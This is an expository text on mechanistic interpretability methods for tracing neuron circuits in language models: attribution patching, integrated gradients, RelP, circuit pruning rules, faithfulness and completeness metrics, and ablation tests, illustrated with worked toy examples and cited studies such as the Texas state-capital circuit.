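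The number and placement of steps also affect the result. EAP-IG takes the gradient at the end of each step, so five steps give each input of the toy function 0.4 instead of the correct 0.5. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the middle of each step, which reduces the error without extra computation, and four steps are then enough to give exactly 0.5. The inventors of integrated gradients recommended 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues found that any number above two worked about equally well for choosing circuits. They suggest that this is partly because a contrasting sentence is much closer to the original sentence than a black picture, the usual baseline for images, is to the original image.

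They also found that EAP-IG's ranking of edges in GPT-2 Small agreed less with exact patching than plain attribution patching's ranking did, yet EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful. The toy function may show why. A circuit that leaves out both x₁ and x₂ because neither matters alone will fail, so matching the exact effect of each unit is not always the right goal. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because circuits chosen by exact patching sometimes beat those from both methods.

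### Dividing the credit with RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass and also avoids the problem of flat gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues based it on layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique from 2015 for explaining classifiers. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time and applied it to individual neurons. The formula is that of attribution patching with a modified gradient:

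estimate = (aₙ − bₙ) × modified gradient of T with respect to aₙ

Only the backward pass changes. The aim is to divide each operation's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to that output. This happens automatically for a weighted sum, because each input's value times its gradient is exactly the amount it added, but other operations need a correction.

A theorem of Euler's shows how large the correction must be. If multiplying all the inputs of a function by c multiplies its output by cᵏ, then

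sum of (input × gradient) = k × output

The shares add up to the output only when k = 1, as in a weighted sum. RelP makes each of the following operations behave as if k were 1 for the given input.

**Normalisation** divides the residual stream vector by its size s. Doubling the vector also doubles s, so the output does not change and k = 0. With ordinary gradients, the positive and negative shares of credit sum to zero. RelP treats s as a constant, which turns the operation into a simple rescaling.

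The activation function Swish, also called SiLU, multiplies its input g by σ(g), a number between 0 and 1. It has no single k, because its shape changes with g. At g = −1 its output is −0.27, but its gradient is only 0.07, so g times the gradient gives about a quarter of the output. RelP treats σ(g), the ratio of output to input, as a constant. At g = −1 this ratio is 0.27, so multiplying it by g gives the whole output.

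An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors from different tokens. The tokens affect both the vectors and the attention weights, so ordinary gradients mix the two effects. RelP holds the attention weights fixed and divides the credit among the vectors. As with direct contributions, this doesn't explain why the head attended to those tokens.

A gated neuron multiplies Swish(g) by u. With σ(g) frozen, doubling the neuron's input doubles both g and u, so the activation grows fourfold and k = 2. With ordinary gradients, each gated neuron on a path would double the credit, and three in a row would multiply it by eight. RelP prevents this by halving the gradient at each product. For g = −1 and u = −3, the activation is about 0.81, and RelP assigns about 0.40 to each factor.

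Because every operation now preserves the total, the shares of all parts of the residual stream, across all tokens, add up to T at any depth. This requires a baseline of zero and no bias terms, because a bias contributes to the output without being an input. If the baseline is a contrasting input instead, the scores may not add up to the difference in T, because RelP computes its ratios only on the original input.

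In the toy function, the sum of the inputs is 2 and the output is 1. Freezing their ratio at 0.5 gives each input 0.5. The results so far correspond to different questions:

| Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Set one input to zero | 0 for each | Would y change if only this input were missing? |
| Input × gradient | 0 for each | Does y respond to a slight change in this input? |
| Integrated gradients, moving both inputs | 0.5 for each | How much of the rise in y came from this input as both grew? |
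| Frozen ratio | 0.5 for each | What is this input's share of the sum that produced y? |
| Set both inputs to zero | 1 for the pair | How much of y depends on the two together? |

Integrated gradients and the frozen ratio always agree for a function of a single sum, if the function is zero at zero and the path runs straight from zero. They can differ once operations are combined. For example, a gated neuron with g = 4 and u = −3 has an activation of about −11.8. RelP attributes −5.9 to each factor, while integrated gradients attributes −6.3 to g and −5.5 to u. Both pairs add up to the activation, so we can't use that to decide which method is better.

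Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP matched exact patching much more closely than attribution patching did. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. RelP did better across eight models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream and smaller gains for attention. These results use scores summed over each block's output, so they do not show how accurate RelP is for a single neuron. For neurons, Arora and colleagues found that RelP gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients with ten steps. The choice of method still matters, since Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP select largely different neurons.

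RelP can also miss inhibition. Suppose one earlier neuron adds 4 to g and another subtracts 10, so g is −6 and Swish(g) is about −0.015. The later neuron is almost inactive, so there is almost no credit to divide, and the inhibiting neuron gets a score close to zero. Without the inhibiting neuron, g would be 4 and Swish(g) would be about 3.9, a change that exact patching would detect. If a feature depends on other neurons staying inactive, some neurons that RelP ranks low are therefore worth patching.

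### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines which part of the target we are explaining. In the previous section's worked example, neuron 1 contributed 1.2 relative to zero but only 0.12 relative to its average activation. If its activation were the same on a contrasting input, its contribution relative to that input would be zero.

A contrasting input is useful when we have a narrow question. "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" differ only in number, so neurons that respond equally to both drop out of the analysis, even if the model needs them to process the sentence. The choice of contrast also affects how much there is to explain. Hanna and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then hands over some milk, so the model should name Mary as the recipient. For the contrast, they changed the second "John" to a third name.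 This left the model with almost no preference between Mary and John, as the average difference between the two names' scores fell from 3.80 to 0.03. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead swapped the two people's roles, so that the other name became correct. A neuron's score in their study therefore measures its contribution to choosing one name over the other, rather than to having any preference at all.

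Contrasting inputs are harder to find for learned features. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the standard edge-scoring forms of attribution patching and EAP-IG need a contrasting input aligned with the original. But we usually know a feature from a list of unrelated passages in which it is active. We could edit each passage just enough to make the feature inactive, but the circuit would then explain the effect of that edit. If a feature for surnames became inactive when we replaced "Kowalski" with "table", we would find neurons that distinguish names from furniture as well as neurons that recognise surnames.

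A zero baseline needs only one input, but neurons with a large activation on almost every input can score highly for every feature. An average baseline removes the constant part of the activation, but the result depends on the text used for the average. For neurons whose activations are usually close to zero, the two baselines give nearly the same score.

Setting a neuron to zero in exact patching may also put the model in a state that it never reaches on real text, and the model can then break even if the neuron is unimportant. Attribution patching and RelP avoid this because they never run the model with the activation set to zero. The baseline for attribution can differ from the one for later tests. In one experiment, Arora and colleagues scored neurons against zero, then tested the circuits by setting the other neurons to their averages.

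### Direct effects, total effects and edges between neurons

The scores so far measure total effects, which include every path from the neuron to the target. To isolate a direct effect, we hold the intervening MLP blocks fixed. With exact patching, we replace the neuron's activation and keep the later MLP outputs at their original values. With gradients, we stop the backward pass at those blocks. The remaining paths run along the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen weights, so the result is the direct contribution from the previous section.

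Suppose neuron A comes before neuron B and both affect a feature score:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Direct contribution to the feature score | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Contribution through the other neuron | 0.72 | none |
| Total effect | 1.32 | 1.2 |

The 0.72 comes from A's effect on B. If RelP attributes 0.9 of B's activation of 1.5 to A, then A is responsible for 60% of B's activation, and 60% of B's contribution of 1.2 is 0.72.

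The direct contributions add up to 1.8, which is what the two neurons wrote towards the feature. The total effects add up to 2.52 because they count the 0.72 twice, once for A and once for B. Total effects help us find early neurons that matter, but we can't add them across layers as though they were separate parts of the score.

The connection from A to B is an edge. Arora and colleagues calculate its weight by treating B's activation as the target, then scale it by B's effect on the final target:

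edge weight from A to B = a(A) × modified gradient of a(B) with respect to a(A)

flow from A through B = (edge weight ÷ a(B)) × B's score for T

In the example, the flow is (0.9 ÷ 1.5) × 1.2 = 0.72. Dividing by B's activation also works when that activation is negative. If B's activation were −1.5 and A contributed −0.9 of it, A would still be responsible for 60%.

Scoring every pair of neurons would be impractical, so Arora and colleagues first kept about 1,000 neurons, which left up to 500,000 possible edges per input. They compared edges that measured only one neuron's direct effect on another with edges that also included paths through other neurons. The direct edges gave more faithful circuits, probably because the other edges counted the same path more than once.

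The choice between direct and total effects also changes how often a neuron appears to be reused. Suppose neuron A has little direct effect on features but strongly activates neuron B, which writes towards fifty of them. Total effects could put A in all fifty circuits. Direct effects would link only B to the features, and A would connect to them through a single edge to B. Counts of neuron reuse are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of effect.

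### Using a feature score as the target

To trace a feature, we run the model on a passage only up to the layer where the dictionary takes its input, so we don't use the later layers or the final output. We choose a token where the feature is active and calculate the feature score from the encoder vector and bias. Then we run the backward pass from that score using RelP's rules and multiply each earlier neuron's activation by its modified gradient.

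As with direct contributions, the target should be the score rather than the feature's activation. We also should not use the distance between the feature score and its original value. That distance is at its minimum, zero, on the original input, so a smooth measure of it, such as the squared distance, has zero gradient there. Hanna and colleagues describe the same problem at the output, where attribution patching fails when the target measures how far the model's predictions have moved.

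Each feature on each token needs its own backward pass. Tracing 1,000 features on 50 passages each, with one token per passage, would take 50,000 backward passes. Exact patching of 300,000 neurons would take 300,000 forward passes for a single feature on a single token.

Published methods for connecting features already contain the necessary calculation. Marks and colleagues score the edge from an earlier unit u to a later feature d in relation to an output target m:

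edge score = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (change in u)

The gradient ∂d/∂u is calculated with the units between u and d held fixed. Dropping the first factor, which connects the feature to the output, leaves an estimate of u's direct effect on the feature. For an active feature with ReLU or JumpReLU, this is also the effect on the feature score, because the activation rises one for one with the score.

Ameisen and colleagues use feature scores as targets in their attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a given prompt. Each edge's weight is the earlier feature's activation times the gradient of the later feature's score, with attention weights and normalisation frozen and the gradient stopped at MLP outputs. They use transcoder features as the units but note that MLP neurons could replace them.

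When we trace a feature to neurons, the dictionary only has to supply the target score, so we don't need to insert it into the model. Marks and colleagues trace features to other features, so they insert their dictionaries (SAEs) into the model's calculation to let the backward pass reach each feature. They then have to treat the reconstruction error as a constant. Otherwise, any change in a feature would produce an equal and opposite change in the error, and the feature's gradient would be zero.

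The closest published tests each cover part of this procedure. Arora and colleagues traced neurons, but their targets were output scores. Marks and colleagues checked their estimates for features against exact patching, but their target was also an output. Ameisen and colleagues changed the strength of transcoder features, not neurons, and observed the effects on other features and on the output. The results generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

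In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) summarise how part of a network responds to small changes in its input, then measure how much that summary shifts when they manipulate a single neuron. When they gave GPT-2 Large a prompt that should continue with "an apple", a neuron that earlier work had linked to the word "an" scored in the top 0.2% of its layer. This example covers only one neuron, whose role was already known, and their "features" are directions in these summaries, not features from an SAE trained on activations.

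The estimates plausibly work at least as well for feature scores as for outputs, because a feature in the middle of the model has fewer nonlinear operations between it and the neurons, and its score is a weighted sum of the dictionary's input. But a small score can be the difference between large positive and negative contributions, so modest errors in each could change the ranking.

To check the estimates for any particular feature, we can patch the 100 highest-ranked neurons and 100 random ones, one at a time, using the same baseline as for the estimates. We then compare the exact effects on the feature score with the estimates. This takes only about 200 partial forward passes. Patching the top 100 together takes one more pass and can reveal redundancy that the individual tests miss.

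## Turning attribution scores into a circuit

An attribution method gives every neuron a score, and most of these scores are close to zero. To get a circuit, we have to choose which neurons to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, point out that most research has focused on improving the scores and has used simple rules to make this choice. But different rules can produce circuits of very different sizes from the same scores.

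### Four rules for cutting the list

The simplest rule is to keep the k highest-scoring neurons. It makes circuits easy to compare because they all have the same size, but k neurons may be too few for one feature and too many for another.

A fixed cutoff lets the circuit's size vary. Marks and colleagues keep every unit whose average effect exceeds the cutoff in absolute value. The right cutoff depends on the scale of the target, so one that suits a feature with a score of 50 could remove every neuron from the circuit of a feature with a score of 2.

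We can avoid this by setting the cutoff as a fraction of the target. In a case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose attribution scores were at least 0.5% of the target, which was the sum of the five highest next-token scores. If the attribution scores were separate positive shares of the target, at most 200 neurons could pass. For a question about Dallas, 257 passed, which is possible because total effects overlap and negative scores offset positive ones.

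Attribution graphs use a fourth rule, pruning by cumulative influence. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge in the graph, then rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If neuron B supplies 0.75 of the output's input and neuron A supplies 0.6 of B's, then B has an influence of 0.75 and A has 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 through B. With the rescaled edges in a matrix N, one calculation gives the influence of every node on every other:

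N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. Ameisen and colleagues sort the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones, up to about 80% of the total influence. To use this rule for a feature, we would replace the output at the end of the graph with the feature score. For a list of direct contributions, a neuron's influence is its share of the total absolute score.

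Suppose we have three lists of contributions that each add up to the target:

- Even: 100 neurons contribute 0.1 each, so the target is 10.
- Dominated: one neuron contributes 9 and ten contribute 0.1 each, so the target is again 10.
- Cancelling: four neurons contribute 6, 5, −5 and −5, and ten contribute 0.1 each, so the target is 2.

| Rule | Even | Dominated | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest, ignoring sign | 5 of the 100 equal neurons | The large neuron and 4 small ones | The 4 large neurons and 1 small one |
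| At least 0.5, ignoring sign | None | The large neuron | The 4 large neurons |
| At least 5% of the target | None | The large neuron | The 2 large positive neurons and all 10 small ones |
| 80% of the total absolute score | 80 neurons | The large neuron | The 4 large neurons |

In the even list, the first rule chooses five neurons arbitrarily. A tiny change in the input could replace all five, which would also affect any count of how often neurons recur across circuits. The two cutoff rules return nothing, although the neurons together account for the whole target. The 80% rule returns a long list, which is correct because no short list accounts for 80% of the target.

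In the cancelling list, the target is small, so the 5% cutoff is also small and neurons with small scores pass it. If the contributions cancelled completely, the cutoff would be zero and every neuron with a positive score would pass.

The 80% rule needs care when one neuron dominates. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold. Taken literally, it would drop the neuron that holds 90% of the total in the dominated list, along with every neuron after it. Including the neuron that crosses the threshold is safer for short lists.

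### Faithfulness and completeness

To find out whether a circuit is large enough, researchers ablate neurons, which means replacing their activations with a baseline and rerunning the model. Let m be the average value of the target over a set of test inputs. We need it in four conditions:

- m(M): the full model
- m(C): everything outside the circuit ablated
- m(M without C): the circuit itself ablated
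- m(∅): every candidate unit ablated

The two standard measures are then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Subtracting m(∅) removes the part of the target that remains without the candidates. If the four values are 4.0, 3.3, 0.85 and 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. The ideal faithfulness is 1. The ideal completeness is 0, despite the name, because a high value means that the model can produce much of the target without the circuit.

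For direct contributions to a feature score, with normalisation frozen, faithfulness and completeness always add up to 1, so completeness adds no information. The sum is no longer fixed when one neuron can make up for the loss of another. In the earlier toy function, min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs at 1, a circuit that contains only x₁ has a faithfulness of 1 because x₁ is enough to produce the full output. Its completeness is also 1, because x₂ is enough when x₁ is removed. Adding x₂ to the circuit lowers completeness to 0.

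Papers define faithfulness and completeness differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness as the divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, so 0 is best. Ameisen and colleagues' "completeness score" measures the share of input to important nodes that comes from features rather than error terms, so 1 is best.

### Signed or absolute scores

If we keep only neurons with positive scores, faithfulness can exceed 1. In the cancelling list, the 5% rule keeps contributions that add up to 12, while the target is 2. With a baseline of zero, that circuit has a faithfulness of 6. The 80% rule keeps four neurons whose contributions add up to 1, for a faithfulness of 0.5.

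In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the two kinds of selection serve different goals. Selecting by signed score keeps the parts that help the model do a task, while selecting by absolute score keeps every part with a strong effect, including those that work against the task. They therefore measure signed selection by its average faithfulness over many circuit sizes, and absolute selection by the average distance of faithfulness from 1. They tested edges scored with EAP-IG in Gemma 2 2B, on sentences where the model has to name the recipient of an object. Signed selection gave an average faithfulness of 3.20, so the circuits preferred the correct name much more strongly than the model did. With absolute selection, the average distance from 1 was only 0.04.

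Ranking neurons by absolute score can push faithfulness below zero in small circuits. This can happen when the scores with the largest magnitude are negative, because the first neurons we keep then all oppose the target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives this as the likely reason for negative faithfulness in its smallest circuits. Nikankin and colleagues tried filling a set share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest by absolute score. On the recipient task, this brought faithfulness closer to 1 in GPT-2 Small, reducing the average distance from 0.041 to 0.022, but in Gemma 2 the distance rose from 0.056 to 0.061. The best share also varied between models and tasks.

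Positive scores are enough to show what activates a feature, but we also need the negative ones to explain how strongly it activates. In the earlier worked example, the score was 1.1 instead of 1.8 because neuron 3 contributed −0.7.

### Combining many inputs

The circuit for a set of inputs depends on whether we average the scores before applying the cutoff, or apply the cutoff to each input and then combine the results. Suppose neuron 1 contributes 0.3 on every passage, while neuron 2 contributes 5 on one passage in 50 and nothing on the others. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.1. If we average first and use a cutoff of 0.2, we keep only neuron 1. If we apply the cutoff to each passage and keep every neuron that ever passes, we keep both. Consensus rules, which keep neurons that pass on a set share of the inputs, fall between the two.

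Averaging first makes sense when the inputs are variations on one template, because the model probably handles them in much the same way. The passages that activate a learned feature are usually more varied, and neuron 2 may belong to a less common way of activating it. How to handle token positions also depends on whether the inputs share a template. When they do, Marks and colleagues average each position separately. In unrelated passages, the fifth token of one doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another, so they add up a unit's effects over all the tokens in each passage before averaging across passages.

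Averages also vary with the sample. When Nikankin and colleagues scored edges on 10 samples of the same task's data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others, as did 6.5% in a small Qwen model on another task. They then resampled the data 10 times and kept only edges whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a cutoff. With signed selection, where higher faithfulness is better, this filter raised average faithfulness in all six validation tests. With absolute selection, where faithfulness should be close to 1, it moved faithfulness further from 1 in four of six. The filter is more lenient than "95%" suggests because they divide the spread between resamples by √10, which makes the interval about a third of its usual width.

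### Choosing the size from a curve

Every rule needs a value for k or for the cutoff. A good way to choose it is to build circuits of many sizes and plot faithfulness and completeness against size. We want the smallest circuit where faithfulness has levelled off near 1 and completeness is close to 0. If faithfulness rises early but completeness stays high, the model probably has backup neurons that the circuit leaves out. If faithfulness rises above 1 and then falls back, the rule added the supporting neurons before the opposing ones.

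Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, using their own completeness score:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.12 to the score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04 for more than three times as many extra nodes. They describe their default of 80% as an arbitrary choice that keeps graphs readable.

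For direct contributions to a feature, we can draw the curve without rerunning the model, because faithfulness is the running total of the kept contributions divided by the sum of all of them. For total effects, we have to rerun the model up to the dictionary's layer at each size. The target should again be the feature score, because with a JumpReLU feature's activation the curve could stay at zero until the score passed the threshold and then jump. We should also check that m(M) and m(∅) differ substantially. If ablating every neuron hardly changes the score, the ratio is unstable, and the neurons may not be what distinguishes these inputs.

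Even a good curve can mislead. A commenter on the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that when we ablate many units at once, the effects of important ones can cancel out, so that a tiny circuit seems to reproduce the behaviour. The commenter suspects that this has happened in recent work on neurons but has not verified it. The risk is greatest for methods that search for the set of units that gives the best result. Ranking neurons by score and varying only k greatly reduces it, especially if we measure the curve on new inputs.

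### The subject-verb agreement experiment

Arora and colleagues used size curves to test whether neurons can give circuits as small as those made of SAE features. They took four types of sentence from Marks and colleagues and had Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject:

| Sentence type | Example | Correct verb | Other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
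| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Arora and colleagues paired each sentence with a version in which the subject's number was reversed. The target was the correct verb's score minus the other form's score, rather than the score of a learned feature. For each sentence type, they averaged the attribution scores over 300 training pairs and kept the k units with the highest averages. They then set all other units to their average activations and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They did this for neurons, for coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and for features from SAEs on those three vectors.

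With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. Each neuron writes to many coordinates of its block's output, so its effect is spread across them. The neurons' scores had more outliers, so fewer neurons were needed to reach the same total. Their scores were also spread fairly evenly over the layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

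SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. Switching to RelP closed this gap for SAEs on MLP outputs, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons (less than 0.05%) came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. The number of different neurons may be lower, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token. For example, in a circuit for the sentences with a prepositional phrase, one neuron in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. The scores in that circuit also show why a curve is useful, since they have no obvious cutoff. The top five are 0.52, 0.36, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.25, and the rest fall gradually.

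Neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs when Arora and colleagues scored them against zero instead of a contrasting sentence. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to SAE features.

Marks and colleagues, by contrast, had found that about 500 SAE nodes explained most of Gemma 2 2B's performance on these sentences, while about 50,000 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But they counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a "neuron", even if no nonlinearity had been applied to it, and Arora and colleagues' results suggest that this broad definition accounts for much of the difference. The neuron-level circuits that did poorly in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark were based on the same definition.

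*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes the match between neurons and learned features as holding "in some settings". That qualification seems right because all four sentence types test the same grammatical distinction, and the paired sentences control for almost everything else. A feature that responds to many kinds of text could need many more neurons.

The comparison also depends on how we treat SAE reconstruction errors. Arora and colleagues included an error term in the circuit if its score was high enough. Each error term counts as one node, although it is a vector with thousands of coordinates, so the SAE circuits look smaller than they are. But Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms of the residual stream SAEs severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and MLP SAEs did less damage. In a report on work at five organisations,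 Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen add that error terms are sometimes so common that they block the trace. To get small graphs, they recommend training the dictionary with 5 to 10 times more active features than we want in the end and then pruning, rather than relying on the dictionary alone.

Neuron circuits have no error terms for MLP blocks, but they leave out attention. The attention blocks keep running during the test, so 200 neurons with faithfulness near 1 do not perform the whole task by themselves.

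### Cutting edges as well as neurons

The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a graph can still be unreadable after we prune the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues prune the edges in a second step. They score each edge by multiplying its rescaled weight by the influence of the node it leads to, then keep the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total. The two steps together typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

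Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can break a circuit into pieces, and Mueller and colleagues note that this may leave no path from the input to the output. A step-by-step method avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the strongest edge that connects to the circuit so far. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* found that a procedure that kept circuits connected improved faithfulness for both scoring methods it compared. Nikankin and colleagues used integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals were much higher than with the step-by-step method, but faithfulness improved only modestly. They take this as a sign that the attribution scores do not fully match the edges' real importance.

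Arora and colleagues tested the edges between their 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on the same agreement sentences. They kept the strongest edges by absolute value and removed any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. With RelP's direct edges, about 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness above 80%, and integrated gradients did worse. They call this 10% of the candidate edges, but they also give a maximum of 500,000. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so 100,000 edges are at least 20% of the candidates. The 10% figure would fit if each pair were counted in both directions.

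By either count, the edges were far less sparse than the neurons. Two hundred neurons, which have at most 19,900 pairs between them, came close to perfect faithfulness when all their connections were intact. This may be because each neuron receives many weak inputs that matter together, and cutting edges by size removes them. For a feature, it therefore makes sense to choose the neurons first and then draw only the strongest edges between them. Those edges can help us read the circuit, but they probably won't reproduce the feature's score.

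## Testing a circuit by changing its neurons

Faithfulness measures a circuit as a whole, so it can be close to 1 even if the scores of some individual neurons are wrong. To test the scores, we use them to predict what will happen when we change particular neurons, then run the model to check the predictions.

### Predict, ablate and compare

The test has four steps, and it is best to run it on passages that we did not use for tracing:

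1. Predict the change in the feature score. If a neuron's attribution score is 1.5 relative to some baseline, then setting the neuron to that baseline should lower the feature score by 1.5.
2. Set the neuron to the baseline on the same token and rerun the model up to the dictionary's layer.
3. Calculate the new feature score from the encoder vector and bias, before the selection rule.
4. Compare the actual change with the prediction.

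To predict the effect of changing a group of neurons in one layer, we add up the predictions for the individual neurons. If the group spans several layers, adding total effects would count some paths twice, so we predict each neuron's effect with the rest of the group held fixed and then add those effects.

Suppose a feature score is 6.0 and three neurons in one layer have attribution scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Ablating all three should lower the feature score to 3.0, but it only falls to 3.9, which is 70% of the predicted drop. Either the effect isn't linear or later layers made up for some of the loss. Over many neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual changes measures whether the ranking is good but not whether the sizes are right, because the correlation would still be perfect if every neuron had half its predicted effect.

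The test is informative only if other blocks sit between the neurons and the dictionary. For a neuron in the last MLP block before the dictionary, the direct contribution formula already gives the exact change, apart from normalisation, so ablating the neuron mostly checks that our code is correct.

### Zero, mean and contrasting-input ablation

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. This can itself disrupt the model if zero is an unusual value for that neuron, for example if its activation is usually between 7 and 9.

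Mean ablation would set this neuron to about 8, a normal value for it. But a neuron that is silent on 90% of tokens and has an activation of 10 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Mean ablation can also create impossible combinations. If two neurons are never active together, setting both to their averages makes both weakly active.

The third option is to replace the neuron's activation with its activation on a contrasting input. The neuron really takes this value, but the replacement adds information as well as removing it. If we replace activations on "Dallas" with those on "Oakland", we remove evidence for Texas and add evidence for California, and either change might weaken a feature for Texas. As with attribution, this test also misses neurons that respond equally to both cities, because replacing their activations changes nothing.

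Li and Subramani also describe optimal ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. This reduces the damage from unusual values, but we have to search for the constant.

They repeated their zero ablations with mean ablations to check how much the choice matters. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was lower, at 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. Their main conclusions held under either method, but a result for a single neuron circuit is more convincing if it holds under both.

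Some studies use steering instead, which multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen factor. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, and a factor of 2 doubles the activation. A negative factor reverses the neuron's effect on the residual stream rather than just removing it. Using a negative factor can show that a neuron is able to change the result, but not how much it originally contributed.

### Redundant neurons and compensation

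Ablating one neuron at a time misses redundancy, as in the earlier example of min(1, x₁ + x₂), where removing either input alone has no effect. It can also miss a neuron when later layers compensate for its loss. Suppose neuron A adds 2.0 to a feature score and also keeps a later neuron B inactive. Without A, B becomes active and adds 1.5, so ablating A lowers the score by only 0.5.

We can detect this by ablating A again while holding the later MLP outputs at their original values. The score now falls by the full 2.0, and the difference of 1.5 from the first ablation is the later layers' response. B will not be in the circuit, because it was inactive on the original input. To find it, we have to look for neurons whose contributions rise after the ablation.

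For two neurons, a simple measure of how they combine is

interaction = effect of ablating both − sum of the separate effects

In the min example, the interaction is 1 − 0 = 1. A positive value means that the neurons act as backups for each other. If the function is x₁ × x₂ instead, with both inputs at 1, removing either input or both lowers the result by 1. The interaction is then 1 − 2 = −1, which means that each neuron has an effect only when the other is present.

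Testing every pair of neurons in a circuit is rarely practical, so it makes more sense to ablate groups, such as the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 neurons, or neurons that seem to have the same role. Groups are most useful when single ablations have much smaller effects than we predicted. We should put neurons that raise the score and neurons that lower it in separate groups, because their effects would cancel if we ablated them together.

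### Matched controls and necessity

Ablating many neurons can damage a model even if none of them matters for the behaviour we are studying. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit and with the same mix of component types. They define

necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

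If the model gets 90% of answers right when intact, 81% with the control ablated and 36% with the circuit ablated, then necessity is (81 − 36) / 90 = 0.5. A value near zero means the circuit matters no more than random neurons do.

They tested five models on six tasks. For each task, they traced 1,000 inputs, kept the neurons that were in the top 10% on at least half of those inputs, and measured accuracy on 200 other inputs. Necessity was clearly positive for addition, questions about the colours of objects and two sets of science exam questions. It was low for Boolean logic and for sentences where the model has to name the recipient of an object.

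In the recipient task, all five models got essentially every answer right, and ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, even though its neurons had high attribution scores on at least half of the inputs. The models may rely mainly on attention for this task, or other neurons may have compensated for the ablated ones. Ablation may also have made the models' preference for the correct name much smaller without reversing it, which accuracy would not show.

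A feature score would show a partial loss. We can adapt the formula by replacing accuracy with the average feature score:

necessity for a feature = (score with the control ablated − score with the circuit ablated) / intact score

This only works if the intact score is well above zero. Li and Subramani's control for neuron circuits matches only the number of neurons, since they are all of one type. But many random neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, so zeroing them changes little. A stricter control would use neurons from the same layers with similar activation sizes. If the circuit still has a much larger effect, we can be more confident that its neurons matter because of what they write, not because they are unusually active.

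### The Texas circuit

The best-known test of a neuron circuit is the state capitals case study from the previous section. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to identify Texas as the state, then Austin as its capital. Anthropic researchers had already found these steps in a different model using transcoder features.

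The trace gave 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues read automatically generated descriptions of them, chose 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted these into six groups that matched the Anthropic study's categories. They then steered each group by a factor of −4, −2, −1, 0, 2 or 4:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
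| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes, to capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. With the Texas group suppressed, for example, the model still named a capital, but of the wrong state, which would be unlikely after an arbitrary disruption. The "state" group may have failed because some of the 234 neurons left out of the groups carry the same information, or because the model doesn't need it for this question.

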